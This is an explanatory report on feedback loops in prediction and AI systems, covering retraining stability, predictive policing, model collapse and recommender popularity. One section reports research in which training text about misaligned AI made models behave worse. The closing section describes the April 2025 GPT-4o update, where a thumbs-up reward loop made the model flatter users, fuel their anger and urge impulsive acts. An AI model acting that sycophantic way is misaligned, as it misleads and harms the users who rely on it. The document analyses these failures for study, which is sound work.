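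The ranking result also requires feedback to be equally strong for every item. Suppose video A has a signal of 1 and feedback of 0.8, because the platform puts it on the home page, while video B has a signal of 2 and feedback of 0.5. Without regularisation, A settles at 5 and B at 4, so the video with the weaker signal ranks first. Hardt allows for unequal feedback and notes that the settled predictions then need not be proportional to the signal. On a real platform, prominence probably helps some items more than others, so the result is best applied to items that get similar treatment. A developer can partly check whether feedback is equal by estimating $\beta$ from successive rounds of retraining. Hardt extends the argument to language models that train partly on text from earlier models, with human text as the stable signal.

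### How delay turns a correction into a swing

Suppose a video platform wants half of its recommendations to come from familiar channels, but the share has just jumped from 50 to 60 per cent. Each month the staff move the share back towards 50 by 1.2 times the gap they see. If they see the current figure, the share goes from 60 to 48, then 50.4, then 49.9. Each gap is −0.2 times the last, so the share overshoots the target slightly and settles quickly.

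Now suppose that the staff see last month's figure. The error $e$ then follows

$$e(t+1) = e(t) - 1.2\,e(t-1)$$

and the share goes 60, 60, 48, 36, 38.4, 55.2, 69.1, 62.9, 39.9, 24.5. In the third month the share is already down to 48 per cent, but the staff are looking at a report of 60 and take off another 12 points. The largest errors in each direction are 10, 14, 19 and then 26 points. Nobody has changed the rule or its strength. The swings grow only because the information is a month old.

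The reason is that the equation's solutions combine two components, each of which grows or shrinks by its own factor every round. The two factors multiply to 1.2, so at least one must be larger than one in size, and its component grows. *Increasing delay as a strategy to prove stability* (2025) lists a product below one among the conditions for such an equation to settle. The error settles under an immediate correction if the correction is less than twice the error, but with a delay of one round the correction has to be less than the error itself.

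Avoiding swings altogether requires a much gentler correction. Berezansky and Braverman (2009), in *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems*, give the exact limit for a correction that arrives $k$ rounds late:

$$a \le \frac{k^k}{(k+1)^{k+1}}$$

where $a$ is the correction as a fraction of the error. The limit is 0.25 for a delay of one round, about 0.15 for two and about 0.11 for three. Without a delay, a correction can remove the whole error at once and never overshoot. So a team that gets its figures late should correct in small steps, although a large error makes a strong response tempting.

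Delay does not always have this effect. In Hardt's model, retraining replaces the old prediction instead of adding to it. If the data arrive a round late, every prediction appears twice and the loop takes twice as long to settle, but the condition on $\beta$ stays the same. Delay is dangerous when people keep adding corrections to something that carries over from one round to the next, such as a ranking weight or a backlog of cases.

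### Saturation and lock-in

No real quantity can grow or shrink without limit. Daily watch time cannot exceed 24 hours or fall below zero, and a click rate cannot go above 100 per cent. A loop saturates when it reaches such a limit, which stops the growth but does not necessarily bring the system to rest. If predictions in the fourth case above cannot go below zero, the widening swings become a permanent alternation between 1 and 0.

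Hardt also treats outcomes that either happen or do not, such as clicks. The model predicts the log-odds of a click, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a click to the chance of no click. The log-odds follow the same retraining rule as before. With $\beta = 1.2$ and a signal of 1, they grow without limit, exactly as in the table, while the probability of a click goes from 50 per cent to 73, 90, 97 and 99.5. A chart of click rates would flatten because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent, but an assessor might mistake this for a weak loop.

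Saturation combined with strong feedback can produce lock-in, where a system has several stable points and its early history determines which one it reaches. Suppose a platform shows two videos of identical quality to 20 people each, with a signal of 0.1 and feedback of 1.2 on the log-odds scale. Eight people click on the first and seven on the second, so the initial estimates are 40 and 35 per cent. The fixed point lies between them, at 38 per cent, and retraining pushes both estimates away from it. After 20 rounds, the predicted click rate is 96 per cent for the first video and 0.6 per cent for the second, because one more person happened to click on the first at the start. If the platform keeps all predictions between 1 and 99 per cent, those limits are the stable points.

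With feedback of 0.5, both videos would end at 55 per cent and the early accident would not matter. This kind of lock-in needs a gain above one somewhere between the end states. The simulation by Pagan and colleagues in which recommendations change people's interests has a similar structure, with an interest of 0.5 as the dividing line.

An assessor cannot detect lock-in from the final state alone, because the first video's high click rate is real and the model predicts it accurately. The assessor would have to run the system again from a different starting point, or show the neglected video to people again.

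### When the dominant loop changes

In Sterman's example of a new product, the reinforcing loop of word of mouth dominates at first, and a balancing loop dominates later as potential buyers run out. The same can happen to a video that viewers share. Suppose 10,000 people might like it, and the number of new viewers each day is half the number of existing viewers, multiplied by the fraction of the 10,000 who have not seen it yet.

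The video gains 450 viewers a day when it has 1,000, 1,250 a day when it has 5,000, and 450 a day again when it has 9,000. The daily gain rises until the video reaches 5,000 viewers, then falls because the balancing loop becomes stronger than the reinforcing one. A gain of 450 a day can therefore come before either a rise or a further fall. A forecaster who projected the growth of 45 per cent a day at 1,000 viewers forward would expect about 13,500 viewers a week later, more than the whole audience.

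Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein (2019), in *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter*, show how to track such changes in a simulation. At every time step, they score each cause of a variable by how much of the variable's change it produced. They multiply these scores around a loop to get the loop's score. They call a loop or set of loops dominant if it explains at least half of the change across all the stocks in the model over a chosen period.

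The answer therefore depends on the period. A link also scores zero whenever its cause is not changing, so a loop can look unimportant when it is only dormant. For example, a loop in which viewers complain about repetition will score zero in a trial that ends before the repetition annoys them. The scores also describe only the simulation, so they cannot identify a loop that the modeller left out.

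### What the predictions assume

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to settle when outcomes don't respond smoothly to predictions. In their example, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining produces 1, 0, 1, 0 for ever, because no prediction matches the outcome it causes. Retraining can also jump between two extremes, however weak the feedback is, if the loss is a straight line instead of a bowl-shaped curve. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that retraining has no guarantee of convergence if any one of the assumptions fails. It may still settle in a particular case.

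Sudden jumps in outcomes are common because people often act on cutoffs. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Data from Wisconsin public schools show a jump in graduation at that cutoff. Doctors who treat every patient above a certain risk create the same kind of jump. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) calls the usual assumed restrictions on a model's influence "necessary in theory, yet patently false in practice". Newer retraining rules avoid these restrictions by choosing at random among several models.

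Strong feedback can also make a stable model hard to find, even where the response is smooth. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that when the ratio is above one, finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard in general. Nobody knows an efficient method for problems in this class.

The basic results also assume that there is only one model. Suppose two companies predict the same outcome and each prediction has feedback of 0.6. Either model would settle if the other stayed fixed. But if both start at zero and retrain together, the total feedback is 1.2 and their predictions go 1, 2.2, 3.64, as in the runaway case. An assessor who tested each model separately would pass both. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, prove that competing predictors can become unstable and even chaotic if they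 update too aggressively.

Another assumption is that people have no memory. In Perdomo and colleagues' framework, a given model produces the same data whenever the developer deploys it. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which this is false. A viewer's attention span halves at each step and then grows by the quality of the latest video, and watch time is quality multiplied by attention span. With a steady quality of 1, watch time settles at 2. If quality drops to 0.5, watch time falls to 1 immediately and then drifts down to 0.5 as the viewer's attention span shrinks. A developer who measured the effect after one step would see only two-thirds of the eventual loss.

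The feedback may also change for outside reasons, such as a new competitor or a holiday season. Hardt shows that the effect of the starting point still fades with retraining as long as the gain stays safely below one. But the model may then keep changing along with the feedback instead of settling.

The simple equations assume unlimited data. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) finds that, with finite samples, repeated retraining carries estimation errors into the data of later rounds. Perdomo and colleagues still prove that retraining gets close to the stable point and stays there, but their proof requires more data in each round and a ratio below one half. Hardt's result also requires every kind of case to keep appearing in the data. If all the non-native speakers stop using a speech recogniser, retraining cannot bring its predictions for them back to the stable signal.

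### Why a stable point can be a bad one

Suppose doctors withdraw treatment from every patient who a model predicts will die. Most of these patients die, so the records match the predictions and retraining produces the same model. The model is stable and accurate, but some of the patients might have lived with treatment. The data can't show this because none of them stayed on treatment.

A stable model can be poor even by the developer's own measure. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a problem in which the only stable model has the highest possible loss. In one version, each retraining multiplies the model's single setting by 0.75, so a setting that starts at 1 falls to 0.75, then 0.56, and approaches 0. The average loss after deployment rises from −0.25 to −0.14, then −0.08, and approaches 0, the worst possible value. (Negative values are harmless because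 only differences in loss matter.) In every round the developer picks the best model for the current data, but deploying it changes the data in a way that raises the loss. The gain is well below one, so the theorem still guarantees that retraining will settle.

Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable models are close to the best ones if the feedback is weak enough. Miller and colleagues reply that the upper bound on this distance can be so loose that it rules nothing out.

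Choosing the model with the lowest loss after deployment does not solve the problem either. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome for two groups of people. Suppose the outcome would occur in 60 per cent of the first group without feedback, and each percentage point by which the prediction exceeds 50 per cent adds 0.3 points to the real rate. The stable model predicts 64.3 per cent for this group, which matches the real rate. The model with the lowest average squared error predicts 75 per cent, but the real rate is then 67.5 per cent.

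The second model's predicted rate is further from the actual rate, but its error is slightly smaller (0.225 against 0.230) because it moves the probability of the outcome further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict. If the outcome is loan default, the lender's error falls because more people in that group default. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however strongly predictions influence them, but adds that such predictions are often undesirable.

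## Checking how data are collected and prepared

If doctors withdraw treatment from every patient who a model predicts will die, the hospital's records will contain no such patients who stayed on treatment. Testing the model on more of the same records cannot show whether any of them would have survived with treatment. Anyone checking data collection should therefore start by identifying, for each kind of record, which earlier decisions determined whether a case could be observed.

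### Cases that never enter the data

Selective observation means that a system's decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. Suppose a lender accepts applicants whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 85 per cent. Two groups of applicants would each repay 90 per cent of the time, but the model predicts 95 per cent for one group and 80 per cent for the other. The lender accepts the first group, sees that 90 per cent repay, and corrects the prediction when it next retrains the model. It rejects the second group, so it has no repayment data to correct that prediction, which stays at 80 per cent.

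Retraining here is a balancing loop for estimates that are too high, but it does not correct estimates low enough to cause a rejection. A test on held-back data would not reveal those errors either, because the lender would be testing its model only on people it had accepted. Pagan and colleagues note that past decisions can shape the data developers use for evaluation as well as for training.

### The urn model of predictive policing

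In predictive policing, selective observation drives the reinforcing loop described earlier, which runs through recorded crime. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop with one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls.

1. The urn holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each colour's share is the system's current estimate of that area's share of crime.
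2. Each day the system draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back.
3. If the officer finds an incident, the system adds another ball of the same colour. Otherwise the urn stays the same.
4. The next day's draw uses the updated urn.

The unvisited area never adds a ball, whatever happens there.

When both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. The system's lasting estimate of how crime is divided between the areas therefore depends on what the officer happened to find early on.

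Now suppose the officer finds an incident on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues prove that the system eventually sends the officer only to B. When the urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, on average 10 of every 21 new balls are red and 11 are black. The extra black balls make later visits to B more likely, which further raises the share of new balls that are black. Whatever the mix, A's expected share of the new balls is smaller than its share of the urn.

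The shift can take a very long time, though, because old balls dilute new ones. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, a rough calculation that ignores chance shows A's share falling to a tenth only after more than 30 billion incidents. Until then, early luck matters much more than the difference in crime. Discarding old records speeds up the loop. If the police retrained the model every six months on only the last six months of records, the ratio of A's records to B's would shrink by a factor of 10/11 each time, and A's share would reach a tenth in about eleven and a half years. So it's worth finding out how long old records stay in the training data.

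Ensign and colleagues simulated forgetting by giving each ball in the urn a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day. They used estimates of drug use in two areas of Oakland, California, which implied 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. Policing in proportion to crime would send the officer to the first area on 56.7 per cent of days. Over 1,000 simulated days, the chance of the officer being sent there rose towards 100 per cent.

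The same loop can run through PredPol, a commercial program that many American police forces have used. PredPol borrows a model of earthquake aftershocks and predicts the crime rate in area $r$ at time $t$ as

$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\omega e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}$$

Here $\mu_r$ is the area's background rate, and the sum runs over its past recorded incidents, at times $t_i$. Each incident raises the predicted rate by $\theta\omega$, and the increase fades at a speed set by $\omega$. The program cannot distinguish a rise in crime from a rise in recording, so a patrol that records an incident raises the score of the area it patrols.

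Calls from the public weaken this loop, because residents can report crime on days when no officer is there. If the system gives reports and police discoveries equal weight, and both follow the true crime rate, then in Ensign and colleagues' formula the first Oakland area's share of visits settles at 59.9 per cent, still about three points too high, instead of rising to 100.

In practice, the weight of discoveries depends on the crime. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses account for around 80 per cent of crime reports, and police on the scene for about 6 per cent. If discoveries made up 6 per cent of the Oakland records, the formula would give 57.1 per cent, which is almost correct. But drug offences often have no victim to call the police, so the urn model is a much better guide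 to a system trained on drug arrests than to one trained on burglary reports.

### Dividing by the chance of observation

Suppose police visit one area on 80 per cent of days and another on 20 per cent, and record 8 incidents in the first and 2 in the second. The raw counts make the first area look four times as dangerous. Dividing each count by its visit rate gives

$$\frac{8}{0.8} = 10 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{2}{0.2} = 10$$

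so the areas have the same estimated number of incidents. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and use it when some people had a better chance than others of entering the sample.

Ensign and colleagues get the same effect by discarding records. The more likely the police were to visit an area, the larger the share of its discovered incidents the system drops. In the example, it would keep 20 per cent of the 8 incidents and 80 per cent of the 2, an average of 1.6 from each area. This changes only the data that go into the prediction program, so a police force could do it without access to the program's code. In the urn simulations, the correction brought the visit rates to the true crime rates. They also ran a version of PredPol 300 times, each for a simulated year. Its patrol rates varied wildly between runs without the correction, but stayed around the right value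 with it, although they were still noisy.

The correction has several conditions:

- **Every area needs some visits.** If police never go to an area, its count and visit rate are both zero and there is nothing to divide. The lender has this problem with the applicants it always rejects. It could lend to a random 5 per cent of them and count each one as 20. With 1,000 rejected applicants, that means 50 loans, and if 45 borrowers repay, the estimate is 90 per cent. The margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, and the price is five defaults.
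- **Rare visits make noisy estimates.** In the policing example, one extra incident adds 5 to the estimate for the rarely visited area but only 1.25 to the other.
- **Only discovered incidents need it.** If residents of the second area phone in 10 burglaries, dividing by 0.2 would turn them into 50. The system has to store whether each record came from a patrol or a call.
- **The visit rates must be real.** A patrol plan is not a record of where officers went.

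The last condition often fails. Gizmodo published an analysis of PredPol's predictions but couldn't establish whether officers had spent their free time in the predicted areas. The few police departments that answered this question either couldn't remember or said that no arrests had resulted. Without a log of visits, nobody can calculate the correction or tell how strong the loop was.

A police force can collect such a log. *Hot Spots, Patrolling Intensity, and Robberies* (Cabrera, Cid and Veneri, 2026) used GPS signals from police radios to measure how long officers were present in each 200-metre square of Montevideo, Uruguay. Squares that had formally left a patrol programme still had about 1,704 minutes of police presence a week, compared with 796 in squares that had never been in it. An analyst who relied on the official patrol map would have treated both groups of squares as unpatrolled.

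### Evidence from real patrols

The urn's loop can operate in a city only if officers follow the predictions, their presence adds records, and those records enter the next prediction. Field studies have tested some of these links, but not the whole loop over many years.

The best-known test took place in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers got a map with 20 small target areas. A random choice decided whether PredPol's algorithm or a human analyst had drawn the map, and the officers did not know which. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared arrests on the two kinds of day. They found no significant difference in the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested. Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled on algorithm days, but these areas also had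 more crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions, and fell from 14.9 to 8.5 per cent in the third. (Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol.)

This is good evidence about the immediate effect of replacing an analyst's map with an algorithm's, but weak evidence about feedback. The algorithm learned from reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, not from arrests, so extra arrests could not raise an area's score. Each division also alternated between days using the algorithm's map and days using the analyst's. If patrols had distorted the crime records, this could have affected both kinds of map, and comparing them would not have revealed it. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests or crimes where officers have more discretion.

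Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied the effect of patrols on recorded crime, which the trial had left open. In November 2019, an American jurisdiction of more than a million people changed the crime types that PredPol used. The software kept calculating the old target areas but no longer sent them to officers, which gave Jabri a comparison group with similar crime risk. Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 target areas. Recorded traffic incidents also appeared to rise, and racial disparities in some arrests increased.

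The loop is therefore balancing if the system uses crimes that patrols mainly deter, such as robbery, and reinforcing if it uses crimes that patrols mainly uncover, such as traffic offences. Cabrera and colleagues' results from Uruguay support the balancing link. When a square entered the patrol programme, police presence rose by 48 per cent and reported robberies fell by 23 per cent, with no detectable rise nearby. Crime analysts chose those squares without a predictive model, but the effect of a patrol shouldn't depend on who planned it.

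Deterrence complicates correcting crime records by dividing recorded incidents by the visit rate. If robbers stay away while police are present, the incidents officers record on patrol days underestimate what happens on other days. The corrected figure then estimates crime under constant patrol, which isn't what a police force needs to decide where to send officers.

Simulations can run the loop for longer than a trial, but they leave things out. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing using real crime records from Baltimore. It compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, an older method that sends officers to places with a high density of past crime. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 per cent chance of detecting each crime there, so one officer detected half of the neighbourhood's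 crimes, two detected 75 per cent and three detected 87.5 per cent.

Both methods concentrated police over time, so replacing the algorithm with an older method would not have removed the loop. PredPol had the smaller average racial gap in police presence in five of the eight settings, and the highest average accuracy in seven. Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol nevertheless amplified bias faster and might do worse over a longer period. However, one measure, the racial gap in shares of police, changed fastest in most settings under a hot-spot method that used only the latest month of records. In some cases the share of police shifted towards white neighbourhoods, unlike in earlier work on Oakland. Patrols did not deter crime in this simulation, so it includes the reinforcing loop but not the balancing one.

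A simulation can also show whether feedback causes a pattern. Semsar and colleagues describe an experiment in which Chapman and others gave PredPol data on crimes scattered at random. Clear hot spots appeared after 48 simulated days, but none formed when the researchers removed the feedback. An assessor can run the same test on any system that has a simulator.

Using only crime reports from the public removes the patrols' influence on the data, but the data then depend on who reports crime. In a simulation of Bogotá that Semsar and colleagues summarise, models trained on victims' reports predicted too few hot spots in districts where people seldom reported crime. The study did not simulate patrols, so this bias came from the data without a feedback loop. A loop could form if poor service then discouraged people from reporting, but the study did not test this.

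Police also do not record every report they receive. *Improving the Fairness* describes research in Kensington, where police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents, while racially mixed communities were less willing to complain at all. Dividing by visit rates does not correct either problem. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's pattern of records with those of similar areas and flagging the ones that differ. This shows auditors where to look but does not estimate how much crime is missing from the records. It could also miss an area if all similar areas under-report in the same way.

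### Generated text in training data

Developers of language models collect much of their training text from the web, which now contains a lot of text that earlier models wrote. A model's output can thus become part of its successor's training data. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* adds that developers still find it hard to detect and exclude such text.

In 2024, many people predicted that this loop would cause "model collapse". In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of a language model on text produced by the previous one. Quality fell over the generations, and rare material disappeared first.

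Chance alone can start this process. Suppose a phrase has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a model generates 1,000 phrases to train its successor. There is a 37 per cent chance that the phrase will not appear. If it doesn't appear, a successor that estimates probabilities only by counting phrases will give it a probability of zero and never produce it. Real language models don't drop to exactly zero, but they learn little about anything that rarely appears in their training data.

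The experiment discarded most or all of the human text after the first generation, which developers have no reason to do. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that errors kept growing when generated data replaced the original data, but stayed within a limit when generated data were added to the originals.

Hardt (2026) works out what happens when each new training set also contains some fresh human text. Let $P^*$ be the probabilities with which people choose the next word in a given context, $P_t$ the model's probabilities after round $t$, and $\lambda_t$ the generated share of the next training set. With unlimited data,

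$$P_{t+1} - P^* = \lambda_t\,(P_t - P^*)$$

so each round multiplies the model's error by the generated share. Suppose people use a stock phrase in 1 per cent of the places where it would fit, and the model uses it in 5 per cent. If 20 per cent of each training set is fresh human text, the model's rate falls to 4.2 per cent after one round, 3.56 after two and 1.43 after ten. Human text acts as a balancing force, even when it is a minority of the data.

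The human share can even shrink over time and the error will still go to zero, provided that the shares add up to infinity or reach 100 per cent in some round. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition. Shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink too fast, and half of the original error remains.

Keeping all the old data slows correction here, because old errors stay in the pool. Suppose each round adds one part fresh human text to four parts generated text, and the first pool was the same size as one round's addition. By Hardt's formula for a growing pool, cutting the initial error to a tenth would take more than 100,000 rounds, compared with 11 if each data set replaced the last. This doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because keeping old data preserves the first pool, and theirs was real data without such an error.

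When there is no fresh human text, $\lambda_t$ is 1 and the equation leaves the model unchanged rather than worse, because it omits the random sampling errors that made rare phrases disappear. Hardt's result therefore shows that human text can pull a model back, but not how much of it a developer with limited data needs. If a language drops out of the human text, as the speech recogniser's lost users dropped out of its data, no text in that language remains to pull the model back.

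The most doubtful assumption is that $P^*$ stays fixed. If people pick up phrases from chatbots, or use chatbots to write, text with a human author's name on it is no longer independent of the model. Selecting text by date can help, since text written before the first popular chatbots were released cannot contain their influence, but it doesn't cover recent events.

Generated data can also improve a model. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* notes that such data were central to reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1. This may be because developers can check answers to mathematics and programming problems and keep only the correct ones. The check adds information that did not come from the model. So it is more useful to ask what was used to check the generated data than to ask only how much there is.

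### Filters, labels, duplicates and weights

Developers change their data again after collecting them, and each step can strengthen or weaken a loop.

**Quality filters** usually amplify earlier judgements. A developer trains a classifier on examples that someone has rated as good, then keeps the pages it scores highly. Suppose 10 per cent of web pages are in a dialect, and the filter keeps 30 per cent of those and 60 per cent of the rest. The dialect's share falls to 5.3 per cent. If the developer filters the original web pages each time, the share stays there, which is a bias but not a loop. If models trained on the filtered pages write the next round's pages, and the same filter is applied to those, the share falls to 2.7 per cent and then to 1.4 per cent.

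An assessor needs to know where the ratings used to filter training data came from. Hugging Face trained the filter for FineWeb-Edu (2024), a large public data set of educational web pages, on ratings by Meta's Llama 3 model. Llama 3's ratings therefore affected which pages later models were trained on. This would become a feedback loop if those later models rated pages for the next filter.

**Labels written by models** pass on the labelling model's errors. If it labels sarcasm as hostility, a model trained on those labels will learn to do the same, and may then label the next data set. Agreement between the two models is poor evidence that a label is right, because one learned from the other. People have to relabel some of the cases, and these should include a random sample. Many teams send people only the cases where the model has low confidence. This repeats the lender's mistake, because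 nobody checks the model's high-confidence errors.

Labels from people are not always independent of AI. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* warns that annotators who do their own work may still be influenced by their use of AI. If annotators are shown a model's suggestion, hiding it until they have answered removes the most direct influence.

**Deduplication**, the removal of repeated text, usually counteracts a reinforcing loop. A model is more likely to reproduce a passage that it has seen many times, and each copy that reaches the web can add another to later training data. Lee and colleagues (2021) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* that models trained on deduplicated data reproduced memorised text about ten times less often. The method works best on exact or near copies. If a model expresses one idea in many different wordings, a filter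 that compares strings of words will keep most of them.

**Reweighting** can counteract a filter or reinforce it, depending on where the weights come from. In the dialect example, a developer who knows the dialect's true share of the web can restore it to 10 per cent by counting each dialect page 1.9 times and every other page 0.95 times. This is the same calculation as dividing by visit rates, and it counteracts the filter because the weights come from outside it. Weights based on the current model's own scores reinforce the filter by giving more influence to pages the model already scores highly. Even good weights can't recover what the filter removed, such as words that appeared only on the discarded pages.

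The order of the steps also matters. If a developer reweights the data before filtering it, the filter can undo the correction. The simplest test is to count the examples from each group or topic of concern before and after every step, and to keep a random sample of what each step removed.

### Text about AI that may shape AI

A language model's training data includes a lot of writing about AI, such as news reports, safety research and novels about machines that turn on their makers. A model that learns from this text how AI systems are expected to behave may behave that way. When that behaviour departs from what developers or users intend, researchers call it self-fulfilling misalignment. This would form a reinforcing loop, because reports of the bad behaviour would enter the training data of later models and make them more likely to repeat it.

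In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) tested how training text about AI affects a language model's behaviour. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how much the text said about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Adding artificial documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced a misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training to make the models helpful and safe weakened these effects but did not remove them.

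This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers chose the documents. But they deliberately increased the amount of such text, so the result does not show how much the ordinary web contributes. The models were also small by current standards. And the experiment tested only one link in the loop. For the whole loop to operate, a model's behaviour must also change what people write about AI, and enough of that writing must pass the next round of filtering.

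Developers can try to produce the beneficial version during data preparation by adding accounts of AI systems that handle difficult situations well. Removing every discussion of misbehaviour is a cruder option, and could leave a model knowing less about failures that its users want to study or prevent. To test either change, a developer can train two small models that differ only in these documents and compare how they behave in situations that the documents do not describe. Using such situations is important because a model can learn to repeat a description of good behaviour without acting on it.

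## Checking training, ranking and repeated generation

Every ranking or training algorithm pushes up some quantity, such as clicks, watch time or thumbs-up ratings. An assessor should identify that quantity and check whether the algorithm's own output can raise it without serving users better. If it can, the system has a reinforcing loop that better data preparation alone will not remove.

### The popularity loop

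Many sites list their most popular items first. People look at the top of a list more than at the rest, so the top item gets more clicks, and those clicks keep it at the top. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, approximated the effect of position by giving the item in place $n$ a weight of $n^{-0.8}$. Second place then gets 57 per cent of the weight of first place, and tenth place gets 16 per cent.

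Suppose visitors to a site like songs A and B equally, and a tenth of the people who look at either song download it. A has 11 downloads and B has 10, so the site lists A first. Each week 1,000 visitors look at A and 574 look at B. After one week A has 111 downloads and B has about 67. After ten weeks they have 1,011 and 584, so A's lead has grown from one download to 427.

A more appealing song can also stay stuck behind a less appealing one. If 15 per cent of the people who look at B download it, B gains 86 downloads a week against A's 100 and never catches up. At 20 per cent, it gains 115 and overtakes A in the first week. B has to be at least 1.74 times as appealing as A to overtake it, and a song in tenth place would have to be 6.3 times as appealing as the song in first to match its downloads.

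Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes MusicLab, a well-known test of this loop. Participants chose among songs by unknown artists, and the site ranked the songs by earlier downloads. A few songs took most of the downloads, and a song's success varied widely between groups that started under identical conditions. Lerman says that quality, measured in a control group, predicted popularity poorly. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, who ran the experiment, reported a more moderate finding in 2006, that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. This fits the example above, where the loop hides moderate differences in quality but not large ones.

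### Whether recommenders make people more alike

Chaney and colleagues also asked whether retraining a recommender on its own results makes users' choices more similar. They simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed, and compared four common types of recommender with ideal recommendations based on each user's true tastes. To measure similarity, they paired each user with the most similar other user, then divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen. Two people who each chose ten items, with five in common, would score 5/15, or one third.

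When Chaney and colleagues trained each recommender only once, the paired users became slightly more alike than they would have been with ideal recommendations, and then the difference faded. When they retrained the recommenders after every round, users kept becoming more alike but didn't enjoy their items more. Users who enjoyed their items less also tended to make choices closer to their partner's. Retraining may not explain the whole difference between the two set-ups, because they also ran for different lengths of time before the first training.

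Newer simulations start from records of real behaviour and let users ignore the recommender. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* simulates two years of shopping on Amazon and listening on Last.fm, with monthly retraining. It varies the adoption rate, the share of choices that users take from the recommender's list. The results depend heavily on the market and the method. On the Amazon data, going from no adoption to full adoption more than doubled the similarity between users for three of the recommenders. On the Last.fm data, similarity rose by 15 per cent at most, and one method, which recommends items similar to a user's earlier choices, slightly reduced it. Sales and listening became more concentrated on popular items over time, but at a slowing rate, so this loop appears to saturate.

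The fall in the variety of what each person consumed, mentioned earlier, is weaker evidence against recommenders than it seems. It occurred at every adoption rate, including zero, where users take nothing from the recommender. The simulated users' own habits probably explain much of it. When they choose for themselves, 40 per cent of the items they consider are ones they have often chosen before, and another 40 per cent are popular with everyone. An assessor reviewing such a simulation should ask for a run with the recommender switched off.

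### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chat models can learn from approval much as recommenders learn from clicks. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses to prompts and reward signals score them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened in detail.

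The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before OpenAI launched the update, its offline evaluations generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different users, the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI also had no deployment test for sycophancy. The company had to choose between the testers' unease and the favourable results, and it launched the update.

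The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in every conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

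The reinforcing path runs from agreeable answers to thumbs-up ratings, from those ratings to a higher reward for agreement, and from the reward back to more agreeable answers. Several things could have counteracted it:

| Possible balancing force | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Primary reward signal | Had restrained sycophancy, but the combined changes weakened it |
| Offline evaluations | Included no deployment test for sycophancy |
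| A/B tests | Measured whether users liked the model, which agreement can increase |
| Expert testers | Noticed a problem, but OpenAI launched anyway |
| Monitoring after launch | Led to a new system prompt within three days of the start, and then to the rollback |

The A/B tests could not provide an independent check because they measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. A model that has learned to win approval will score well on a test that measures approval.

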